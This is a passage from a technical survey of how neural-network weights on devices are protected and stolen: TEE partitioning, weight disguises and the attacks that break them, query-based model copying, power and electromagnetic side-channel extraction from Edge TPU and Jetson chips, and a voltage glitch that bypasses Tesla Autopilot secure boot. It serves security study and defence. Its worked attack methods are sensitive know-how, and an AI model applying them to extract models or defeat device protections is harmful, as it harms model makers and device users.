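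The data passing between the layers still needs protection, because it could help a thief work out the slices. Suppose a layer on the graphics chip multiplies its input by 3, and the secret input is 5. The TEE adds a random 8 and sends out 13. The graphics chip returns 39. The TEE has already calculated that the 8 contributes 24, so it subtracts 24 to get the correct result, 15. The TEE must use a new random number each time. It can also spot-check the returned results with a short calculation, which would reveal tampering on the graphics chip. Most designs against theft don't include this kind of check.

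On average, TEESlice did about 5 percent of the computation inside the TEE. Four of the earlier designs needed to do 82 to 95 percent there to protect equally well against theft. (ShadowNet's share can't be adjusted.) On a desktop with Intel's TEE, SGX, a medium-sized image classifier handled 64 pictures a second with TEESlice, compared with 8 when it ran entirely in the TEE and 289 with no protection.

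Zhang and colleagues report no loss of accuracy, and their statistical test found none overall, but some individual models did become less accurate. The same classifier fell from 79.9 to 76.8 percent on a task with 100 kinds of object. TEESlice also requires the maker to build the model this way from the start, so it cannot be applied to a finished model.

### Disguising the weights that stay outside

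A weight disguise lets an untrusted chip do the multiplication without having the true weights. For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might have a weight matrix with the columns (2, 1) and (1, 3). For the input (1, 2), the outputs are 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 and 1×1 + 2×3 = 7.

The TEE triples the first column, doubles the second and swaps them. The graphics chip receives the columns (2, 6) and (6, 3), and calculates 14 and 12. The TEE swaps these back and divides by 3 and 2, which gives 4 and 7 again. It has done only two divisions. In a real layer with hundreds of columns, this method saves the TEE a great deal of computation.

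Scaling a column changes its length but not its direction, so a thief can match disguised columns to those of the public model that the developer started from. Suppose the public model has the columns (2.1, 1) and (0.9, 3.1). The disguised column (6, 3) points in almost exactly the same direction as (2.1, 1), so the thief knows where it belongs. Real columns have several hundred numbers, so an accidental match is very unlikely. Zhang and colleagues used the public model to recover 95 percent of the weights that ShadowNet had disguised.

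*Game of Arrows* (2025) showed that five widely used disguises preserved the directions of the weight columns, and proposed a replacement called ArrowCloak, which Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. Before shuffling the columns, ArrowCloak adds a different multiple of a single secret column to each one. This changes their directions, and the earlier attack did hardly better against it than an attack with no access to the weights.

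However, everything ArrowCloak adds lies along the same line. Liu and colleagues found that line by looking for the strongest pattern shared by all the disguised columns. After removing it from both the disguised and the public weights, they could match directions as before. In a layer with columns of 768 numbers, this leaves 767 dimensions to compare.

The attack by Liu and colleagues, which did not query the protected model, restored 99.92 to 100 percent of the columns to their original positions. The recovered classifiers agreed with the originals on 94 to 99.5 percent of test inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.6 percentage points.

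ArrowCloak's designers had also argued that undoing the disguise was as hard as Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem cryptographers believe is very difficult. Liu and colleagues point out that the argument runs in the wrong direction. The designers rewrote the disguise to look like the hard problem, but a proof would have to show that anyone who can undo the disguise can also solve the hard problem.

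Using more secret columns protects the model better but gives the TEE more work. Liu and colleagues tried 64 to 512 of them on a language model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The stolen copy agreed with the original 95.5 percent of the time with 64 columns and 48 percent with 512, which is about what guessing would achieve. But with 512, the TEE needs about a third more multiplications to remove the secret columns from the output of a 768-by-768 layer than it would need to compute the layer itself.

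### Why the disguises keep failing

In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a common cause across seven published schemes. They found that the disguises all came from four operations: shuffling columns, scaling columns, changing a few scattered weights, and adding a pattern built from a few secret columns. Any combination of these leaves much of the columns' directions intact. All four are popular because they change the matrix in such simple ways that the TEE can undo them with little computation.

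Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, works against the most general combination of the four. Some schemes regularly change their secret numbers so that a thief cannot collect data about one disguise for long. Collapse exploits these changes by comparing at least four disguised versions of the same weights, since whatever stays constant between them belongs to the model. Finally, the thief retrains the recovered model on a small set of the device's answers, at most 1 percent of the size of the original training data. The attack produced close copies of models protected by earlier schemes.

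They also propose a stronger disguise that mixes rows and columns. On average, it left the thief no better off than someone with no access to the weights. But they tested it only against the existing Collapse attack, not a version adapted to the new disguise, and ArrowCloak had done just as well against the attack it was built to stop.

Shortcuts that save computation can also expose disguised weights. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines a design that shuffles the weights and hides the data with random noise, much as TEESlice does. To save work, the system builds its noise from a fixed stock prepared in advance. Because the stock is fixed, an attacker can learn to filter out the noise, then recover the secret shuffles layer by layer until all the weights are exposed.

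### Amulet and MirageNet

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) disguises a matrix so that no column points in its old direction. In the same small matrix, with columns (2, 1) and (1, 3), the TEE subtracts twice the second row from the first, then adds the second column to the first. The columns become (−5, 4) and (−5, 3). The input (1, 2) needs a matching disguise and becomes (1, 4). The graphics chip calculates 11 and 7, and the TEE subtracts the second from the first to recover the correct outputs, 4 and 7.

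The second layer can work directly on the first layer's disguised output, so the TEE doesn't have to remove the disguise between layers. The TEE only disguises the input at the start and restores the answer at the end, so Amulet needs two exchanges with it for each inference, however many layers the model has.

Networks also contain steps that are not multiplications, and the disguise can disrupt these. One common step, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If the disguise has combined 4 and −7 into −3, the chip cannot apply ReLU to each number separately. Before such a step, Amulet therefore switches to a disguise that only shuffles the numbers and multiplies them by positive values. Negative numbers stay negative, so ReLU works correctly, and Amulet returns to the stronger mixing afterwards.

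Changing the disguise slows the model and makes it larger. Amulet ran 2.8 to 4.8 times slower than an unprotected model on a laptop's graphics chip, but 8 to 9 times faster than a model run entirely inside the TEE. One large image classifier grew from 223 to 677 megabytes. The answers stayed the same. Mao and colleagues also used Intel's SGX. They expect the design to work with other TEEs, but the timings could be quite different on a phone.

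Amulet's designers offer a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. The proof treats each layer separately, with independent random mixing on either side. In the attention blocks of language models, however, Amulet has to use the same mixing on the way in and out. If a thief multiplies two of the disguised matrices from such a block, the mixing in the middle cancels, and some properties of the original product survive, such as the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. The thief therefore learns something about the originals, though far less than the weights themselves. Amulet is not among the seven schemes that Zhou and colleagues analysed, and its designers' evaluation relies on the proof and on statistical comparisons of the weights. An attack built specifically for Amulet would be a better test.

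*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) protects image models, whose weights come in small grids called kernels. It subtracts a secret mixture of random kernels from each real one, adds decoys and shuffles the order. Suppose a real weight is 5 and the random kernels have 2 and 4 in the same place. With secret proportions of a half and a quarter, the mixture is 2, so the device stores 3. For an input of 10, the graphics chip multiplies the stored weight and the two random weights by 10 and returns 30, 20 and 40, along with useless results from the decoys. The trusted execution environment (TEE) holds the secret proportions and calculates 30 + 10 + 10 = 50, the same result as multiplying the real weight by 10.

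To save computation, the published algorithm uses the same proportions for every kernel in a layer, so it subtracts the same mixture from all of them. The difference between two disguised kernels therefore equals the difference between the two real ones. A thief would still have to deal with the decoys and the shuffling, but ArrowCloak was broken because it used one mask for a whole layer. The evidence on speed is also thin. The abstract gives a saving of 16 percent over comparable schemes, but beside that number is an unfinished editing note to supply the actual figure.

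### Copying a model through its answers

Even with a perfect TEE, the model's outputs must leave the secure area, and a thief can use them to learn about the model. A company that runs its model on a server can count queries, charge for them and block suspicious accounts. But someone who holds a device can disconnect it from the network and query it continuously.

For very simple models, a few answers are enough. Tramèr and colleagues explained how in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Imagine a model that estimates the probability that a customer will repay a loan, using two inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the resulting score into a probability p. The conversion is reversible, since the score is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The thief needs three answers:

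| Inputs | Probability returned | Score | What the thief learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.269 | −1 | The bias is −1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.731 | 1 | The first weight is 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.182 | −1.5 | The second weight is −1.5 − (−1) = −0.5 |

The thief now has the whole model. A model of this kind with 100 inputs would take 101 answers.

Neural networks are harder because the steps between their layers prevent such a direct solution. But in a network that uses ReLU, the output changes along straight lines with sharp bends, and each bend marks a point where one unit switches on or off. An attacker can locate the bends, measure the slopes on both sides, and work out the weights layer by layer. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used this method in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) to recover a network with 100,000 weights almost perfectly, using about 3 million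 queries.

Their method needs the network's exact numerical outputs, but many products show only the final label, such as "cat". Zhang and colleagues found that all 24 popular Android apps they checked did this. Showing only the label no longer looks like a good defence against exact recovery, because Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, recovered nearly a million weights from labels alone.

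These attacks work on fairly simple networks and require the attacker to choose inputs very precisely. A model that takes rounded numbers from a camera is harder to attack, and a language model with billions of weights is thousands of times larger than these networks. Exact recovery is therefore a real threat to small models, but it does not yet make protecting large ones pointless.

Most thieves would settle for an imitation trained on the device's answers, usually starting from a public model. An imitation trained with few queries performs poorly. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the thief could request labels for less than 1 percent as many examples as the training data contained. One classifier identified ten kinds of object with about 95 percent accuracy, while its imitation reached 20 percent.

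Somebody who holds the device can quickly make the queries needed to imitate its model. Zhang and colleagues describe imitation as expensive because it usually takes tens of thousands of queries, but at the 8 pictures a second that their test computer managed entirely inside the TEE, 30,000 queries would take about an hour. Even 3 million would take less than five days.

### The gap between a protected device and its answers alone

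Any device that runs a model for its holder also lets the holder query it, so no TEE design can protect the weights better than a sealed box that only returns answers. Mao and colleagues therefore exclude query attacks from their threat model and aim to limit a thief to those attacks. The useful measure of a design is how much better a thief does with access to everything outside the TEE than with the answers alone, given the same number of queries.

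Zhang and colleagues measured this for three image classifiers on four tasks each. The table gives the average accuracy of the stolen copies as a multiple of the accuracy achieved with the model's answers alone. The last column gives the same ratio for attempts to tell whether a picture was in the training data, where 1.00 means guessing.

| Design | What the TEE protects | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Identifying training data |
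|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| ShadowNet | Steps without weights; disguises the rest | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| Serdab | First four layers | 4.03 | 1.34 |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 3.92 | 1.28 |
| Magnitude | Largest 1 percent of weights | 3.91 | 1.25 |
| SOTER | A random fifth of the layers | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| TEESlice | All privately trained weights | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Answers alone | The whole model | 1.00 | 1.00 |

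The five earlier designs add delay and complexity but stop very little theft. ShadowNet did no better on average than leaving the model unprotected. TEESlice comes close on average to the ideal, in which a thief sees only the model's answers, but results varied. In one case the thief's copy reached 31 percent accuracy against TEESlice and 15 percent using answers alone, while in others TEESlice protected the model slightly better. In a further test with up to 30,000 queries, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between TEESlice and the ideal.

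TZ-LLM keeps the whole model inside the secure mode, so it should match the bottom row against an attacker who uses only software. It may offer no more protection than the top row if the attacker can read the memory hardware.

Even the result in the bottom row is little evidence of safety in absolute terms, because the thief in these tests had few queries. With more queries, the imitation improves and seeing the weights becomes less useful. A maker could have the TEE count inferences and slow down after a certain number, which might suit an app that checks a face once a day. But a car's camera system has to process many pictures every second, and any limit low enough to hinder a thief would also stop the system from monitoring the road.

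## Reading a model from a chip's emissions: Google's Edge TPU and Nvidia's Jetson

A trusted execution environment controls which software can read a model, and encryption protects the weights in storage. But the processor still has to compute with the decrypted weights, and its power use and electromagnetic field change as it does. Someone who holds the device can measure those changes from outside the chip, without decrypting the model file or taking over the operating system.

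### Why the emissions depend on the numbers

A chip stores a number as a row of bits, with a high voltage for each 1 and a low voltage for each 0. To change a bit, it has to move a small electric charge, which draws current from the power supply. Changing 0000 to 1111 moves more charge than changing 0000 to 0001, so it draws slightly more current. Moving charges also create a magnetic field, which a small probe near the chip can pick up.

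Attackers predict the signal's strength with one of two counts. The Hamming weight is the number of 1s in a value, and it is usually a good predictor when the chip sends the value from one part to another. The Hamming distance is the number of bits that change when a new value overwrites an old one. If 1111 overwrites 0111, the Hamming weight is 4 and the Hamming distance is 1.

Researchers call a recording of the signal a trace. A single trace often shows where one layer ends and the next begins, because different layers produce different patterns. A single weight affects the signal far less, so recovering its value takes many traces and statistical analysis.

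### Testing candidate weights on one multiplication

Suppose a chip multiplies an input the attacker knows by a secret weight, which is 3, 5 or 7. The attacker feeds in four different inputs and measures the signal during each multiplication. For each candidate weight, the attacker then calculates the four products and counts the 1s in the binary form of each. For example, a weight of 5 and an input of 3 give 15, which is 1111 in binary and has four 1s.

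| Input | Measured signal | 1s if the weight is 3 | 1s if the weight is 5 | 1s if the weight is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 7.8 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 13 | 4.3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Correlation with the signal | | −0.03 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

Correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Only the counts for 5 follow the signal, so the weight is 5. On a real chip, other activity adds noise, and the correct candidate may stand out only after thousands or millions of traces.

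A layer multiplies many inputs by many weights and adds each product to a running total, so an attacker can recover the weights one at a time. Once the attacker has the first weight, they can calculate the total after one step, then guess the second weight and test it in the same way. For nine 8-bit weights, this means testing 9 × 256 = 2,304 candidates, compared with nearly 5 billion trillion for guessing all nine together.

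### The first attacks, on microcontrollers

Researchers developed this kind of analysis in the 1990s to extract secret keys from smart cards. *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) applied it to neural networks on two microcontrollers, the 8-bit ATmega328P found on the Arduino Uno hobby board and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. The attack used known random inputs and no training data. It recovered the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, the activation functions (steps such as ReLU that follow a layer's sums) and the weights. *BlackJack* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the copies' accuracy was less than 1 percent below that of the originals.

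Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) note in *TPUXtract* that the weight recovery failed on the more complex chip, a 32-bit microcontroller, and that the attack missed several layer settings in image networks.

Small microcontrollers are easy targets because they run slowly and carry out one instruction at a time, so each multiplication appears at a separate point in the trace. The attacker may not need a probe, since Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021), in *Leaky Nets*, measured the current through a small resistor in the chip's supply line. Faster chips that do many multiplications at once are harder to read, and for several years it was unclear how well the method would work on them.

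### TPUXtract: the architecture from an Edge TPU

Google's Edge TPU (tensor processing unit) is a chip that runs only neural networks, at up to 4 trillion operations a second. Google has not published its internal design or instruction set. Kurian and colleagues attacked one on a Coral Dev Board, a small computer for developing products with the chip.

Earlier attacks on similar chips trained a classifier on traces from known networks, so they could only recognise those networks. Training on every possible network is infeasible because a layer's trace also depends on the layers before it. For example, if the first layer produces more data, the second has more work to do. Kurian and colleagues counted 5,528 possible configurations for a single layer, or about 30 million for two layers.

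TPUXtract avoids this problem by recovering one layer at a time. The attacker records the chip's emissions while it runs the unknown model, then does the same for every possible first layer on the same board. Software slides each of these layer recordings along the recording of the unknown model and picks the one with the highest correlation, which gives the first layer's settings and the point where it starts. The attacker then keeps that layer, tries every possible second layer after it, and continues to the end of the model's recording.

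The researchers used professional laboratory equipment. A motorised table moved a sensitive probe across the chip to find the spot with the strongest signal. An oscilloscope recorded the signal, and a separate device detected the start of the computation so that the recordings lined up. The researchers also removed the board's fan and heat sink.

The attack took about three hours per layer, nearly all of it spent recording the test layers. At that rate, the 28 layers of MobileNet V1, a small image classifier, would take three and a half days. The largest network in the tests, with 242 layers, would take about a month.

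Kurian and colleagues tried the method on 18 published image networks and recovered 99.91 percent of the layer settings on average. They made no mistakes on 14 of the networks. The errors on the other four were small, such as reading a layer of 965 nodes as 963.

This accuracy figure doesn't cover some of the connections between layers. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier ones, and the trace doesn't show where the second input comes from. For layers that add their inputs, the researchers could find the source by setting earlier weights to zero and watching the signal weaken, but this requires a way to change the model. The method didn't work for layers that join their inputs instead of adding them. In their tests, the researchers assumed that the attacker would guess all these connections correctly.

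The attacker must also be able to run other models on the chip, which a development board allows. If a finished product accepts only signed models, the attacker would have to record the test layers on a second board, where the signal may differ slightly.

TPUXtract recovers a model's architecture but not its weights. The architecture is still useful to a thief because it often shows which public model the developer started from, and the attacks on partly protected models in the previous section relied on having that public model. On some devices, a thief can learn the architecture without a probe. STMicroelectronics' weight encryption, for instance, leaves the architecture readable in the program code.

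Much cheaper equipment can reveal part of the same information on other hardware. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2022) held a $3 magnetic sensor to the power cable of a desktop graphics card and recovered the detailed layout of the neural network running on the card.

### BarraCUDA: weights from Jetson boards

Nvidia's Jetson boards are small computers with a graphics processor, which makers build into products such as robots, drones and cameras. In *BarraCUDA* (2025), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues extracted weights from two of them, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano. They knew of no earlier attack that had recovered weights from a graphics processor through its physical emissions.

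BarraCUDA assumes the architecture is already known. The same group's earlier paper, *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), showed that emissions and timing can identify the architecture, but Kurian and colleagues point out that this method only works for networks the attacker has seen before.

A graphics processor is a difficult target because it runs many calculations in parallel and their timing varies. Horvath and colleagues therefore began with an identical board and a model whose weights they could set. By studying Nvidia's software, they worked out the order in which the chip adds up its products. They then changed one weight at a time to find when the signal changed. They used this timing to find the relevant parts of the target's traces, then tested candidates as in the small example above.

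Horvath and colleagues targeted EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of weights. The table gives their results when the board processed one picture at a time. The parameters are the weights and, on the older board, also the constants called biases.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Layers attacked | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
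| Traces needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect the traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Calculation per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

At six minutes each, 9,564 parameters take one machine about 40 days, and a million would take more than 11 years. But the work divides easily between machines, so a thousand of them would finish a million parameters in about four days. On the older board, the attacker doesn't need more traces to attack more layers, since each recording can cover the whole network. Horvath and colleagues could not afford the computing for a full extraction, but they think a well-funded company or government could.

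The newer board multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the results in a single instruction, so in most layers the signal depends on four weights at once. An attacker then has to test about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. The first layer was an exception because the test network had only one input channel.

An attacker who chooses the inputs can get around this by setting three of the four to zero, so that only one weight affects the result. This worked on a separate single-layer network, where about 300,000 traces were enough on average. Deep inside a network, the attacker controls a layer's inputs only indirectly, and Horvath and colleagues haven't shown that the method works there.

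Processing more pictures at once gave little protection. When the Orin Nano processed 16 at a time, 500,000 traces were still enough to find a weight, though collecting and aligning them took five days.

Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access to the boards. That may be possible for a robot in a locked factory, but it doesn't help a company that sells cameras to the public.

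### What is still impractical for large models

An attacker has to know a layer's inputs to test its weights. For the second layer, these are the outputs of the first, which the attacker calculates from the weights already recovered. A mistake in one layer therefore leads to wrong predictions in the next. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels*, reviewed the published attacks and concluded from simulations that these accumulating errors make current weight-extraction methods inefficient.

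Their review also shows that test conditions usually favour the attacker, who faces no countermeasures and has an identical device to practise on. Every attack on weights also requires knowing the model's architecture first.

Size is an even bigger obstacle for language models. At five minutes per weight, recovering the 8 billion weights of Llama-3-8B would take one machine about 76,000 years. In *Spilling the Neural Tea*, an April 2026 post on a blog run by a professional association for computer architects, Rakin (2026) wrote that no existing side channel could reliably recover weights at this scale. Rakin, who researches such attacks, thought full recovery might be too ambitious even for smaller image models.

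Rakin expects attackers to aim for a model that behaves like the original on the inputs they care about. For this, they may need only rough facts about the weights, such as how many are zero, which are negative, or how many bits each one has. They could then train an imitation that fits those facts. This seems the more likely threat to a large model, because a thief with the device can already collect as many of its outputs as time allows. Nobody has yet established how much these facts would improve the imitation.

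Small models are much more exposed. At BarraCUDA's rate for 8-bit weights, one machine would take about ten weeks to recover the 20,410 weights in STMicroelectronics' sample network, and twelve machines would take less than a week. This is only a rough guide because BarraCUDA's rate comes from a Jetson. A network of that size could well be easier to read on a simple microcontroller.

### What emissions reveal about the user

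These attacks aim to steal the maker's model. Emissions can also reveal what a user is doing with a device, which harms that user, so even the owner of a free public model has reason to care about side channels.

*Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* (Liu, van Hoek and colleagues, January 2025) describes an attack called ScaAR that guesses what kind of picture a network is processing. The attacker feeds labelled pictures to a device, records its emissions, and trains a second neural network to match the recordings to the labels. The second network can then guess from a single recording whether a new picture shows, for instance, a dog or a ship. The attacker doesn't have to know the first network's weights or how the chip works.

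The researchers tested ten categories at a time, so random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. When an AMD programmable chip ran a network called ResNet18, the attack used the chip's emissions to identify handwritten digits with 92.8 percent accuracy and small colour photos with 89.4 percent. With a much simpler network, accuracy on digits fell to 45.6 percent. On a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, the attack identified the small photos with 96.3 percent accuracy, while the network itself classified only 72.4 percent of such photos correctly.

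ScaAR could also read the network's output category, with up to 93.7 percent accuracy. When the researchers removed and remounted the probe on the AMD chip, accuracy in one test dropped only from 84.4 to 80 percent. Emissions from an untrained network did not reveal the category, which suggests that the leak comes from the trained network's calculations and not from the image data moving through the chip.

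Liu, van Hoek and colleagues imagine an antenna hidden near a locked phone that is labeling its owner's photos. They tested under easier conditions, with the probe at a carefully chosen spot on an open board that ran one inference at a time. They also slowed the Raspberry Pi's processor because their oscilloscope was too slow to capture its signals at normal speed. A phone in a closed case with dozens of apps running would be much harder to read.

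They also made a first attempt on a language model with half a billion weights, running on a Raspberry Pi 5. The length of the signal revealed how many tokens the model produced. They also detected a statistical difference between the emissions for two tokens, "H" and "Sad", the beginnings of "Happiness" and "Sadness". Reading a conversation would be much harder, because each token could be any of many thousands. But a language model takes each token it produces as input for the next, so any method that recovers its inputs would also recover most of its answer.

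### Masking and shuffling

Metal shielding and added electrical noise can weaken the signal, but a thief who can open the case can remove the shielding. The two main defences inside the chip, masking and shuffling, come from cryptography.

Masking splits each secret number, such as a weight, into random parts so that the chip never handles the number itself. Suppose the weight is 5 and the chip uses 8-bit numbers, which wrap around to 0 after 255. The chip picks a random number, say 200, and pairs it with 61, because their sum, 261, wraps to 5. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, the chip multiplies each part separately and gets 88 and 183 after wrapping. These add up to 271, which wraps to 15, the correct product. The chip picks a new random number for the next inference. Each part is random by itself, so an attacker can't learn the weight from the signal of one part alone. An attacker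 can still combine the signals from both parts, but this takes many more traces.

The chip has to keep the parts separate through the whole network. This is difficult for a step like ReLU, because the chip must find out whether the total is negative without adding the parts, which takes a long series of operations on single bits.

Shuffling changes the order of the multiplications for every inference. If the chip shuffles nine weights, a given moment in the trace corresponds to the weight the attacker is targeting only one time in nine, and the correlation falls to about a ninth of its original value. The number of traces an attacker needs grows with the square of that drop, so a simple attack needs about 81 times as many. Adding up the signal over all nine moments partly offsets this increase. Ganesan and colleagues repeated the CSI NN attack on a design that shuffles in hardware, and their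 copy was much less accurate than the original.

Horvath and colleagues suggest a measure with less overhead for networks with 16-bit weights. The chip could start each running total with the secret bias instead of zero, so the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together. This raises the number of combinations from about 65,000 to more than 4 billion. The measure doesn't work on the 8-bit networks they tested, because those store the bias in a different format.

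These defences don't help much with products already on sale. *No TPU Left Behind* (2026), by the team behind TPUXtract, explains that masking generally needs special circuits and that shuffling assumes a chip that does one multiplication at a time. The Edge TPU does many at once, and it cannot make simple if-then choices.

Their alternative is to train several versions of each layer that do the same job with different weights. For every inference, the device picks one version of each layer at random. Since the chip can't run only the version picked, it runs them all, multiplies the unwanted results by 0 and the wanted one by 1, and adds them up. The table gives the measured overhead of this defence, not of masking or ordinary shuffling.

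| Protected network | Versions per layer | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Inference time | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, two layers | 2 | +0.6 | 3.4 times | 2.3 times |
| Handwritten digits, two layers | 8 | −0.5 | 5.1 times | 4.3 times |
| Small colour photos | 2 | −0.5 | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| EfficientNet, first two layers only | 3 | −0.3 | 3.2 times | 1.04 times |

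Protecting only the two EfficientNet layers that BarraCUDA had attacked barely changed the model's size. But it slowed inference from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds, so a camera could process about 16 pictures a second instead of 51.

The security gain is modest for that overhead. Kurian and colleagues measured leakage with a standard statistical test, in which a score above 4.5 means that the emissions detectably depend on the data. Two versions reduced the score for the digit network's second layer from 312 to 101. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so an attacker could offset this reduction by recording nearly ten times as many. The first layer's score fell only from 155 to 152.

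With eight versions trained to differ much more from one another, the leakage score fell below 4.5 for most of the second layer but still reached 42 in the first. The researchers attributed the first layer's leakage to the input, which the defence does not hide. The defence would therefore do little against an attack like ScaAR. The researchers also didn't try to extract weights from a protected model, which would be a better test than the leakage score.

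### Why small microcontrollers often go without

Shuffling suits a microcontroller in one respect, since the chip already does its multiplications one after another. But the chip has little time, memory or energy to spare, and shuffling requires it to generate a new random order for each inference. It also can no longer read the weights from memory in order, which is usually fastest.

Masking takes more computation because splitting every weight in two doubles the number of multiplications, and steps like ReLU add more slow work. The chip also has to split the weights again for each inference, because an attacker could average out a split that never changed. A network with 20,410 8-bit weights would need about 20 kilobytes of new random numbers each time. For a battery-powered sensor that spends most of its energy on inference, doubling the work would cut battery life roughly in half.

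A chip with masking or shuffling in its hardware would avoid much of the delay, but the extra circuits would raise its price, and makers of cheap sensors choose chips largely on price. Neither defence stops voltage glitching.

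## The Tesla Autopilot computer: encrypted weights and a voltage glitch

Tesla's cars have most of the protections described so far, including signed software, encrypted storage, and weights that are decrypted only in the neural processor's protected memory. Researchers got past the signature checks by lowering a chip's supply voltage for an instant.

Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, can steer, brake and change lanes, but the driver has to stay alert and ready to take over. Its neural networks run on a computer that receives images from the car's cameras and sits in a flat metal box above the glovebox.

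Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob, doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin, broke into the Tesla Autopilot computer with the independent researcher Oleg Drokin. They began with Hardware 3, which Tesla introduced in 2019, and presented the attack in Hamburg on 27 December 2023 in the talk *Back in the Driver's Seat* (Chaos Computer Club, 2023). They then repeated it on Hardware 4, which dates from 2023, and presented that work in *Glitching AP4* (Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues) at RuhrSec, a security conference in Bochum. The slides are undated, but they are probably from the conference's meeting on 20 and 21 February 2025.

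### Signed software, encrypted storage and encrypted weights

Tesla built Hardware 2 and 2.5 around Nvidia chips and left the storage unencrypted. Since Hardware 3, each board has had two chips of Tesla's own design, and the storage has been encrypted. The Hardware 4 chip contains a main processor, a neural processor and several small helper processors. Among the helpers, a security processor checks software at start-up and manages keys, and a safety processor handles the encryption key for the weights.

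Secure boot on this chip relies on certificates, which are signed files that state whose public key is whose. It works as follows:

1. The security processor starts with code in read-only memory.
2. This code reads Tesla's root certificate from a flash chip on the board, calculates its hash, and compares the result with a hash stored inside the processor chip.
3. If the two match, the code trusts the root certificate and uses it to check a second certificate, which in turn vouches for the one that signs firmware.
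4. The firmware certificate verifies the next piece of software, and the usual chain of checks continues up to the Linux system on the main processor.

The root certificate needs the hash comparison because no higher certificate can vouch for it. Everything after step 2 depends on that one comparison.

A piece of hardware between the main processor and the storage chip encrypts data on its way to storage and decrypts it on the way back. A thief who removes the storage chip therefore can't read the data on it, but software running on the main processor can read the files normally.

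Tesla protects the weights separately. Its servers encrypt them with a weight encryption key before sending them to the car, and send that key in a separate message that is encrypted and signed. The safety processor verifies the signature, decrypts the weight key, re-encrypts it with a key belonging to the chip, and stores the result in flash. Linaro's firmware scheme uses the same kind of re-encryption. When the car loads the model, the safety processor recovers the weight key and has the weights decrypted inside the neural processor's secure memory, and the decrypted weights never leave it.

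### How a voltage drop gets a false certificate accepted

Transistors switch more slowly when their supply voltage falls. If the voltage falls far enough, a result may not be ready when the processor moves on to the next step, so the processor may store a wrong value or skip an instruction. A very short drop has no effect and a long one makes the chip restart, but a drop of intermediate length causes an error while the chip keeps running.

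The researchers replaced Tesla's root certificate on the flash chip with their own and signed the software below it with their own keys. Without a glitch, the hash comparison fails and the chip does not start. But if a glitch disrupts the processor during the comparison, it may continue as if the hashes had matched. The later signature checks then pass without another glitch, because the signatures are valid under the false root certificate.

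On Hardware 3, the researchers used this to start a recovery version of Linux that allows remote login, in place of Tesla's hardened one. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight*, the glitch had to fall within a 25-microsecond window, or about 40,000 clock cycles on the 1.6-gigahertz chip. The security processor has its own power supply line, so the researchers could disturb it without heavy equipment, but they took several months to get the shape of the voltage drop right.

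The tools for the attack cost only 600 euros, according to Notebookcheck, and The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla’s autopilot mode* reported that the circuit board came from a local scrap dealer.

### One success every six seconds

Kühnapfel and colleagues measured the glitch's success rate on one Hardware 4 chip. They made 60,083 attempts at 33.38 a second, which took 30 minutes. The glitch worked 292 times, or about once in 206 attempts and once every six seconds.

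Each attempt has a 99.5 percent chance of failing, but a small controller can restart the chip and try again 30 milliseconds later. If the attempts are independent, an attacker has about an 80 percent chance of getting in within ten seconds and a 99 percent chance within thirty. These figures are for a set-up that the researchers had already tuned, and another board might need some adjustment first.

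The attack on Hardware 4 was mostly the same as on Hardware 3. The researchers had to remove more components from the board and deal with a new file system, but they found no new protection against glitching. Hardware 4 was already in cars in 2023, so its chip design was finished before the Hamburg talk, and this result doesn't mean that Tesla ignored their warning.

Keysight, which sells equipment for this kind of testing, called the method the most basic form of fault injection and thought any professional hardware security lab could do the same. The company was surprised that such a sensitive product had no defence against it. Certification schemes assign points to an attack based on the time, skill and equipment it needs. This attack needed little equipment and, once tuned, hardly any time.

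### Keys in memory and keys in hardware slots

After a successful glitch, the attacker can choose what software the helper processors run and read their memory. Whether a key stays secret then depends on where the chip handles it.

Some keys stay in a key slot, a small store inside the chip's encryption circuit. Software can have the circuit encrypt or decrypt data with the key in a slot, but it cannot read the key. Other keys pass through ordinary processor memory at some point. The table gives Kühnapfel and colleagues' results for Hardware 4.

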